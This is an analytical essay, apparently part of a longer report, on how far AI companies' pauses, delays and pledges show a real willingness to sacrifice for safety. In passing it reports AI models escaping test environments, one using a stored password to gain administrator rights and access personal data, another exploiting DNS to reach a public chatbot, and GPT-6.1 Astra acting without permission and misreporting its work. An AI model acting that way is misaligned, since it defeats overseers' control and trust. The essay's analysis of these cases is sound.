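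**Usage limits** support the safety explanation for April and the shortage explanation for June. In April, Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but promised participants up to $100 million in free usage. A company badly short of chips would be unlikely to give so much away. (The figure uses April's list price; the same number of tokens would have cost $40 million at June's price.) In June, customers paying by the token had full access to Fable 5 from the first day, while subscribers, who pay a flat monthly fee, had it included only until 22 June. After that they would need extra credits, and Anthropic said it would restore the model to subscriptions "when sufficient capacity allows". When Fable 5 came back in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, then needed credits again.

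Compute was scarce in June and probably in April too, since Claude was already failing under the load that spring. But Anthropic dealt with June's shortage by limiting flat-fee customers while selling without restriction to everyone else. It could also have sold Mythos Preview by the token in April, at a price high enough to limit demand. A shortage can explain why subscribers didn't get the model in April, but it is a much weaker explanation for why a company offering $125 per million tokens couldn't buy it. This is probably the strongest argument for Anthropic's account of the spring. It would be weaker if enough customers had been ready to pay that price to strain Anthropic's servers anyway.

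**New chip supply** is ambiguous evidence on whether a compute shortage delayed the release. *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions*, a LessWrong post, assumes that Mythos is a very large model that runs efficiently only on newer hardware. It estimates that Anthropic and its cloud partners would not have enough of that hardware until late 2026, when Mythos might cost only twice as much to run as an Opus model instead of about five times. Anthropic was already charging twice the Opus price by June. If the hardware estimate was right, Anthropic released the model before the shortage ended, which counts against compute as the reason for waiting. But the new model may have needed less hardware, or Anthropic may have obtained the chips early. Testing the explanation would require the dates when new chips began serving customers, because a company can announce a supply deal long before any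 of the chips are running.

The order in which organisations got access mostly fits the safety explanation. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. A company rationing chips for profit would have started with its biggest spenders. It would also have had good business reasons to include some of the launch partners, such as Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and runs much of its computing. It is harder to find a business reason for putting water suppliers and the maintainers of free software ahead of ordinary corporate customers.

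The timing of the release doesn't show whether safety or the cost of running the model delayed it, because Anthropic introduced the new safeguards and the cheaper model on the same day. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards were holding up the release. The price cut suggests that the need to make the model more efficient might have delayed it too. Safety caused the last month of the delay if the cheaper model was ready in early May and was held back for the classifiers, but the cost of running the model caused it if the classifiers were ready first.

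The comparison is much cleaner after 9 June, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and sell at the same price, so they should need about the same chips. The main difference is the safeguards. A compute shortage can't explain why Anthropic offered the version with more safeguards to everyone and kept the other for vetted partners. Anthropic kept this distinction in the autumn. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals, which again chose users by who they were. The government had some influence, since Anthropic had been consulting it about expanding access to Mythos 5 from the start.

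This restriction probably costs Anthropic little. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never trigger a classifier, and in those the two versions perform about equally well. Anthropic mainly loses sales to customers who want help with hacking or advanced biology and won't accept the weaker model's answer. The restriction is good evidence that Anthropic will give up those sales for safety, but they may not amount to much. The spring restriction kept a whole model from nearly everyone and could have cost far more, but the shortage of computing power makes the amount uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten.

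In June, Anthropic also began requiring business customers of both models to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It acknowledged that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A shortage of computing power wouldn't explain the requirement, which does nothing to relieve one. But safety may not be the only reason for it, because the data may also help Anthropic catch rivals who are copying its model.

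### Promises of a share of compute

Scarcity has the opposite effect on promises to spend compute on safety. In the example at the start of this section, a company whose chips are all busy gives up only $10 million a month by withholding its model. If it gave safety researchers the chips that the model would have used, it would lose the $90 million a month that those chips earn from existing products. Lending idle chips to researchers would cost almost nothing. So when chips are scarce, spending compute on safety can be much stronger evidence of willingness than delaying a release.

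OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It set up a "superalignment" team to research how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

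If that report is right, the episode sets an upper limit on how willing OpenAI was to keep its promise at the time. A shortage of chips made the promise harder to keep but not impossible, because the chips OpenAI refused the team were available for other uses, which the company valued more than keeping its word.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had moved 5 to 10% of its compute to safety work. Nobody can tell whether this is a retreat from the earlier 20% without knowing what each figure is a percentage of, how long each allocation lasts and what counts as safety work.

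The 2023 promise applied to the compute that OpenAI had secured by then, so the amount did not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips in July 2023 and had a million of the same kind in September 2026 (both figures are invented). The old promise would cover 20,000 chips, or 2% of the later total, so a promise of 5% of the later total would be larger, at 50,000 chips. The total is also open to interpretation, because "secured" could include chips ordered but not yet received, and "compute" could mean all of a company's chips or only those it uses for research. If 60% of the chips serve customers and the rest go to research, 10% of research compute is 4% of the whole.

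The phrase "over the next four years" is just as unclear. OpenAI could have meant that the team would have 20,000 of these chips for all four years, or that it would receive a quarter of that amount, the equivalent of 20,000 chips running for one year, spread over four. On either reading, OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the compute near the end, so a low figure after ten months didn't prove a breach, though that defence became much harder to believe once OpenAI dissolved the team.

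The 2026 statement describes compute that OpenAI had already moved to safety work, but doesn't commit the company to keeping it there. If a company spends 10% of its compute on safety for one week and nothing for the rest of the year, its share for the year is about 0.2%. How much OpenAI gave up also depends on what the chips were doing before. It had paused some of its training that summer, which may have freed chips that it could lend to safety researchers with little loss to its other work. But in September it was turning away new subscribers for lack of chips. If the chips it moved could have served those subscribers, OpenAI gave up revenue by moving them.

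The hardest question is what counts as safety work. Research into controlling future models surely does. Fable 5's classifiers do too, in a sense, but Anthropic had decided it couldn't release the model without them, so running them is also part of selling it. Suppose a company reports that 8% of its compute goes to safety, with 5 points spent on running classifiers on its products, 2 on tests its customers demand, and 1 on research it would not otherwise have done. Only the last point is clearly a sacrifice for safety. The company could also raise the total without buying or reassigning any chips, by relabelling work that another department already did.

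The word "moved" is ambiguous. OpenAI may have given safety work an additional 5 to 10% of its compute, or safety work may now use 5 to 10% in total. If safety work was already using 4%, its share would be between 9% and 14% under the first reading, but could have grown by only one percentage point under the second.

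## Training pauses: deliberate delay, response to an incident or ordinary schedule

When a company withholds a finished model, outsiders can see that it isn't on sale. Training happens inside the company, so when executives say they have postponed a run, outsiders usually learn the original date and the new one from the same announcement. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training twice and scrapped a model, and Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models. To judge willingness from these episodes, an observer has to know what stopped, for how long, and what the company would have done otherwise.

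### Why a pause is hard to measure

A company may leave weeks or months between pretraining runs while it refines and tests the last model, prepares data or waits for chips. If it announces a pause during such a gap, it gives up nothing.

Release schedules also slip. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024, but by November Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point", as The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported. Outsiders disagreed about whether the model was finished. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped, at a time when all three leading developers were disappointed with their latest large training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed instead that Anthropic had finished the model, found that it worked well, and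 kept it in-house to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither explanation involved safety, but if Anthropic had called it a safety delay, outsiders would have had no good way to contradict it.

Postponing a run also frees chips, which the company can use to refine existing models or run small experiments. Anthropic has a strong reason to keep its chips busy because it owes around $450 billion under cloud contracts, most of which it can't cancel, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Some of the largest contracts require payment "regardless of actual usage".

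Work done during the wait can make up some or all of the lost time. Suppose a run needs 100,000 chips for 12 weeks, and the company starts it six weeks late. If nothing else changes, the run finishes six weeks late. If the company has 150,000 chips by the time it starts, the run takes eight weeks and finishes two weeks late. If experiments during the wait have also cut the computation needed by a quarter, the run takes six weeks and finishes on the original date.

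### What Altman said about GPT-5 in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. At an MIT event in April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. In May, he told a US Senate committee that OpenAI had no plans to start training it in the next six months.

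The letter asked OpenAI to wait until late September, and by Altman's account OpenAI was going to wait until at least mid-November anyway. Its conduct might have looked like compliance with the pause, but nobody could infer from the lack of a GPT-5 run whether it was willing to pause. Altman was correcting an early version of the letter, which had said that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and he didn't claim that the lack of a run showed willingness.

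His answer was also narrower than the letter's request, because he was talking about GPT-5 and the letter covered any system more powerful than GPT-4. He said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out. A company can make GPT-4 more powerful without developing a GPT-5.

### Anthropic's delay from November to January

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main passage from Amodei's essay of 30 November. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) before training its next generation of models. It therefore delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to gain time to protect the model's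 weights better and improve its alignment.

These dates allow for a wide range of delays. If Anthropic meant to start on 30 November, a six-week delay would move the start to 11 January. If it meant to start on 1 November and starts on 31 January, the delay would be 13 weeks.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before going public in the United States. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic wrote that it had delayed pretraining to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. It warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a detailed attack on the company's account, quotes the prospectus as putting the delay at "more than a month".

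The essay gives alignment as a second reason, while both reports on the prospectus mention only theft. Anthropic may have found another use for the time after October, or its lawyers may have included in the prospectus only the reason that mattered most to investors.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that before Anthropic began moving the latest 100 or more employees to safety projects, it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and the running of finished models. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, began replacing outside software with its own, and started checking whether major new algorithms were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end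 of September, according to thezvi, so 100 people are about 2% of the company, though a larger share of its technical staff.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies to pretraining, not to all of the company's research and development. Anthropic also kept launching products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches mentions one exception, a hold on the general release of some newer models until Anthropic has better classifiers for detecting misuse.

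Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. His claim needs checking against the prospectus, where Anthropic also revealed that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator rights on another organisation's system, and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic responded by suspending some cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

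Those were responses to incidents in which Anthropic's own models escaped, but the pretraining delay was mainly meant to improve protection against outsiders stealing the weights. This difference supports Amodei's account. The escapes may still have persuaded Anthropic to raise its standard for alignment, even if no single one triggered the delay.

### An ordinary gap between runs?

A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to use its time and computing power for post-training. The public record is consistent with this. Even the staff transfers fit, because people from the pretraining team would be easiest to spare when no run was due.

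Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date before the company moved it. Outsiders also won't see the training run begin, and Anthropic alone will decide when the security and alignment work is good enough.

The prospectus is the best reply. Tech Trenches itself concedes that a false statement there carries legal risk, and believes for that reason that Anthropic did move something. The filing date matters too. Anthropic disclosed the delay in October, so it didn't miss its November start and then pass the failure off as caution. (Its engineers could have known in October that they would miss the date, but that would have made the sentence in the prospectus misleading.)

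The legal risk protects investors better against an invented delay than against a real one described without its other causes. If Anthropic had never planned an earlier run, it would have had a serious legal problem. But suppose it had planned one for November, chose in October to wait for better security, and knew that some of the chips it needed would not arrive until late December. The prospectus would be accurate but incomplete, and the choice would have delayed the run by a week or two at most.

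Another commenter, Jacob Young, argued that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. This is a good argument against an outright sham, such as a secret pretraining run, because many employees would have to know about it. It is much weaker if the pause was an ordinary gap in training, because an engineer who knew that the chips were late and that colleagues were working hard on security would have no false statement to report.

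RogerDearnaley, also commenting on LessWrong, said the delay should be judged together with Anthropic's other sacrifices, especially moving researchers from capabilities to safety. These strengthen his case, because a company that only wanted to present a scheduled gap in training as a deliberate pause would not need to reassign its senior technical leaders. If the transfers were real, it would also be hard to get those leaders back in January, so how long they stay in their new jobs will help show whether the transfers were real.

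The cost of the delay itself is very uncertain. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next generation of models would raise revenue by 20% (an invented figure), releasing it six weeks late would lose Anthropic about $1.6 billion in sales. Anthropic would lose almost nothing if it made up the time later, or if something else would have held up the release anyway.

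Because the low end is so close to zero, the episode sets almost no minimum for how much the company would sacrifice. The delay still makes it more likely that Anthropic is willing to make a real sacrifice, though of unknown size, because a willing company would be more likely than an unwilling one to postpone the run and move its staff.

### Publicity and the share price

Tech Trenches thinks Anthropic's AI warnings appear suspiciously close to its product launches and fundraising. Amodei published his first pacing essay 10 days before the launch of Opus 5.5, and the second 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company presented the delay to investors as a risk before the listing, and to everyone as leadership on safety afterwards.

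The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events that autumn. It released models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November, filed the prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Of the 91 days from September to November, 80 fell within 11 days of at least one of these events, so a publication date chosen at random would have had an 88% chance of doing the same.

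Anthropic's reasons for the delay may also differ from its reasons for announcing it. A desire for publicity could easily explain why Amodei featured the delay in an essay on 30 November, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic first disclosed the delay within about 94 pages of risk factors, alongside a warning that the company might lose money. thezvi thinks that Anthropic used the prospectus to look as normal as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the company had reason to keep quiet about a sacrifice made purely for safety.

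Investors could also have influenced the delay because protecting the weights has commercial value, particularly for a company about to list at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. The commercial value of the alignment work is less obvious, although customers do prefer models that follow instructions.

Anthropic's shares were up about 7% on the morning of 30 November and 15.9% over the day. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so the many funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches accepts that it can't tell how much of the rise the essay caused.

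The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. Before the listing, estimates of Anthropic's value ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Even at the low end, 15.9% is about $240 billion, far more than a six-week change to a training schedule could plausibly add or subtract. An observer could compare Anthropic with other shares that MSCI added that day, and check whether the gain lasted after the funds had finished buying. But even a good estimate would only show how investors reacted. Judging willingness requires knowing what the executives expected when they chose to delay, before 26 October.

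### The 14-day wait

Under a new rule, Anthropic must wait 14 days before using a finished frontier model for capability research, but researchers can still use it for alignment, security and other safety work during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The rule probably slows Anthropic's research only slightly for now, because its researchers can still use the previous model. If a new model would speed up their work by 10%, they would get as much done in 14 days with the old model as in about 12.7 days with the new one, so they would lose a little over a day. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose a week. The delay also depends on Anthropic's usual testing time. If it normally tests a model for ten days before its researchers can use it, the rule adds only four days.

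The 14-day rule should set a company back further as AI does more of the research. thezvi reads Anthropic's core business plan in the prospectus as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The rule restrains that activity, so keeping it in 2028 might be strong evidence of willingness, while keeping it in 2026 is weak evidence. A company that accepts the loss of a day may not accept the loss of a week.

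It is also unclear how anyone would detect a breach. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and safety work can be very hard to separate from other research. An engineer who uses a new model to repair faulty training exercises may make the next model better behaved and more capable. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge such cases. But Tech Trenches finds no commitment in the essay to have anyone check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. It also quotes Amodei's own argument for legislation against him: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

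### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's pauses have more obvious causes. In July, some of its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a report by the Bulgarian news outlet Standart. The company announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

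An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release played a central part in the breach, but the two-week pause applied to models it did mean to release. That could still be sensible if both kinds trained in similar environments with the same weaknesses. Still, a company's statement that it "paused training" is incomplete unless the company specifies which training.

OpenAI said it was ready to slow down again if it couldn't guarantee enough control over its models, and within weeks it had to do so. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and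 a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September.

Reports differ on what else stopped. According to Mint, OpenAI halted training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most powerful models. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes a narrower halt, only of the training of top models on tasks that involve external tools. A model in pretraining reads text and doesn't use tools, so on the narrower account OpenAI could have continued pretraining its next model throughout.

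The length of the pause is just as unclear. On 17 November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "briefly" paused training for its most capable systems and had "only recently" resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. If "recently" means within the previous two weeks, the pause lasted between five and a half and seven and a half weeks, counting from 25 September, which is about as long as the minimum delay Anthropic announced.

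On the day of Bloomberg's report, OpenAI released a new top model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the company had really stopped training its most capable models for most of the previous eight weeks, it must have done most of the work on this one before the pause, finished it very quickly afterwards, or continued some kinds of training during the pause. All three would be consistent with what OpenAI announced, but the company would have given up a different amount in each case.

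The September pause is fairly weak evidence of willingness, like most pauses that follow a failure. OpenAI also had investors to reassure, since it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI did have a choice about stopping other work with its most capable models, since it could have repaired one environment and let the rest continue. But it may have feared that the other environments had the same flaw.

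Outsiders know much more about how this pause began than about how Anthropic's delay began. OpenAI reported the date of the incident, how long it took for the alarm to go off and how long it took for the run to stop. A voluntary delay has no such trigger, so outsiders have much less to document. The pauses that are easiest to verify therefore tend to be those the company had least choice about.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

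On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. This was a separate decision about a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot.

The model had failed OpenAI's own tests. It sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used external tools when it was unsafe to, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting on its work. However, it was less likely than before to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI apparently found it hard to make a model more persistent without also making it more likely to exceed its instructions.

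Nobody outside OpenAI needed to know about these results, so this decision is better evidence of willingness than the September pause. The company could probably have released the model on time and described its persistence as an advantage. According to The Free Press Journal, the cancellation came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which would have been a good occasion to promote a new model.

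There are two reasons for caution. OpenAI might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra as a poor product even if nobody had mentioned safety, because customers don't want a model that ignores their limits and misreports its work. Anthropic, by contrast, said it withheld Mythos because the model was too good at something dangerous. OpenAI's decision also came three days after it had disclosed the chatbot incident. If GPT-6.1 Astra had then caused a similar incident at a customer's company, the internal test results would have been very embarrassing.

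OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, just 50 days after the announcement and two and a half to seven weeks after the October release it had planned. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the extra sales a better model would have brought in.

OpenAI's shortage of chips in September could also have contributed. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, and its token prices were 20% lower, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive to run, waiting for its successor saved chips. OpenAI hasn't mentioned this as a reason, and the failed tests are enough to explain the decision.

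OpenAI did sell a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, and compares GPT-6.2 Sol with it in the November announcement. Whatever stopped GPT-6.1 Astra therefore didn't stop the whole generation. The cause could be a problem with Astra's test results or a shortage of chips for the larger model.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The table lists the records that would best distinguish a deliberate delay from the alternatives, and whether each was public in early December 2026.

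| Case | Useful evidence | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2023 | OpenAI's training plans from before the open letter | No, only Altman's statements |
| Anthropic's delay | A schedule from before the decision, with the November start date | No |
| Anthropic's delay | Whether chips, data and software would have been ready in November | No |
| Anthropic's delay | What the reserved chips did while they waited | No |
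| Anthropic's delay | The standard that security and alignment must meet before the run starts | Only in general terms |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | A record of which jobs used each new model in its first two weeks | No |
| OpenAI's August pause | Which runs stopped, and when each restarted | Partly: the type of training, the two-week length and one restart date |
| OpenAI's September pause | Whether pretraining continued, and the date when other training resumed | No exact date, and reports differ on what stopped |
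| GPT-6.1 Astra | Results for 6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the two safety evaluations where 6.1 did worse | No, OpenAI's safety chief mentioned the two evaluations but press reports didn't identify them |

According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a new kind of evidence in November when it released figures showing how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, and it called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI proposed using it to measure the pace of development.

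If every company published such a series, a long pause in pretraining might appear as a stretch without improvement, but so might an ordinary gap between runs or a failed run. The figures would also miss much of the improvement from post-training. More broadly, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers talk of "pacing" to talk of a pause. A company can at least record perplexity before it knows whether it will later want to claim a delay.

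## Pledges that depend on rivals or are rewritten under competition

A company that holds back may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that carry on, but it loses much less if those rivals hold back too. AI companies know this, and some of their pledges are now conditional, meaning they apply only if a condition is met, usually that rivals do the same.

### How a rival changes the decision

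Suppose two companies each have a model that fails a safety test. Each has to decide whether to hold its model back without knowing what the other will do. One of them, Alder, values the possible outcomes like this (the numbers include whatever Alder thinks safety is worth):

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Alder goes ahead** | 2 | 1 |

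Alder would most like both companies to hold back, and would least like to hold back alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* to Alder on average, and going ahead is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as going ahead when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or when *p* is at least one half.

Another company, Birch, differs from Alder in one number. It gets 4 instead of 2 if it goes ahead alone:

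| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Birch goes ahead** | 4 | 1 |

Going ahead is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always one more than the 3*p* Birch would get by holding back. Birch therefore goes ahead whatever it expects its rival to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios compared the AI companies' situation to it.

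If one of these companies holds back when nothing else stops it, it must be Alder. Going ahead is harder to interpret. Suppose there are 1,000 companies like Alder and 1,000 like Birch, and half of the Alders trust their rivals to wait. Then 500 companies hold back and 1,500 go ahead. A third of those that go ahead are Alders that would have waited if they had expected their rivals to wait. Seeing a company go ahead therefore lowers the probability that it is an Alder only from 50% to 33%. In the earlier calculation, which left out rivals, a breach lowered the probability of willingness to about 5%.

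Suppose the rival's training run fails, so it will have nothing to release for a year. Alder no longer risks waiting alone, and it holds back because that is worth 3 to it and going ahead is worth only 2. Birch would still go ahead if doing so were worth 4. But much of that value may have come from winning customers before the rival could, and Birch can now win them just as easily in six months. If the stall cuts the value from 4 to 2, Birch holds back too, and an observer can't tell the two companies apart until the rival recovers.

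The penalty for waiting alone may also change. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers group 80,000 Hours, points out that a month's pause now puts a company about a month behind. Against a rival whose AI did all of its research, the same pause could put it several months behind. If waiting alone were worth −2 to Alder instead of 0, holding back would be worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), and Alder would need to be 75% sure that its rival would hold back too. Alder could therefore stop holding back even if it cared about safety as much as before.

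### Clauses that tie safeguards to rivals

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's).

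Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Rodriguez paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out the conditions.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by five percentage points, a second model with slightly better safeguards might add only half a point, because attackers can already use the first. OpenAI could honestly call this a small increase, and so could the next company to follow. The promise to acknowledge an adjustment is more useful to outsiders, because they would learn when OpenAI had decided that a rival's conduct justified weaker safeguards. In September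 2026, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He could use the clause without contradicting himself, but he would have to explain why the result wasn't reckless.

Anthropic's conditions are more elaborate. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, includes an appendix on what the company would do in three situations involving competitors. The appendix covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The last row of the table describes a situation that the appendix leaves out.

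| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Likely cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while it believes it has "a significant lead" | Fairly low, because no rival is close |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for safety | To at least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | Moderate, because rivals also pay for safeguards |
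| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Low, because it may not have to wait |
| Competitors are close and at least one can't make a strong case for safety | No delay | High |

The promises to delay apply when a delay would sacrifice comparatively little, and they may seldom apply. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. One careless competitor with a highly capable model is enough to cancel the promise to match the others. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

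It gives a serious reason for these limits. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches accepts this reasoning but objects that nobody forced Anthropic to remove its founding promise.

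The strength of the argument against pausing alone depends on how much influence a company loses when it falls behind. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei writes that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Both points make a lone pause look less harmful than the policy suggests. But a company that stopped for a year might fall too far behind for anyone to copy it.

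Google DeepMind and Meta have moved in a similar direction, since they too have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause alone.

### What a conditional offer shows

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that leading developers in several countries slow or pause their training together, with a way to verify that everyone had done so. It argued that a single company's pause would achieve much less. Five days later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the proposal and the releases as mismatched and Anthropic's own willingness to take part as vague.

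The releases don't contradict the proposal, because no rival had agreed to pause. Google and Meta both launched AI products the same week. Alder and Birch would both have gone ahead in that position, so the episode doesn't show which of them Anthropic resembles.

Offering to stop if everyone else does can also cost a company very little. In AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, calls the coordination a slowdown would need "highly unrealistic". If there is a 5% chance that everyone joins, and the pause would cost the company $300 million, the offer's expected cost is only $15 million.

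A joint pause might benefit the company that proposes it. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by Fudan University, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition in its current state or slow its rivals to make room for its own development. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had a related objection to Amodei's September plan, which includes an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. He said a handful of powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everyone. If a pause would keep each company in its current place, a third-place company's decision to join is better evidence of willingness than the leader's.

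A company could make a conditional offer more informative by stating in advance exactly what would satisfy the condition. A company that says only "We will pause if others do" can later decide that the others haven't really paused. Outsiders could more easily tell if it broke its promise had it said, "We will stop pretraining within 14 days if these four companies do."

### Rewriting a rule before it applies

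Anthropic's central promise used to have no condition about rivals. The summary of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, each level of capability required certain safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have them in place before reaching the next level.

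A company that means such a promise has different preferences from Alder and Birch. Suppose Cedar values waiting alone at 2, with Alder's other numbers unchanged. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, which is always more than the 1 + *p* from going ahead. Readers of the old policy could reasonably think Anthropic had preferences like Cedar's, but under version 3.0 it promises only to do roughly what Alder would.

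Some people at Anthropic thought the old promise had never been that firm. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if other developers didn't, and that the company was responsible for this impression.

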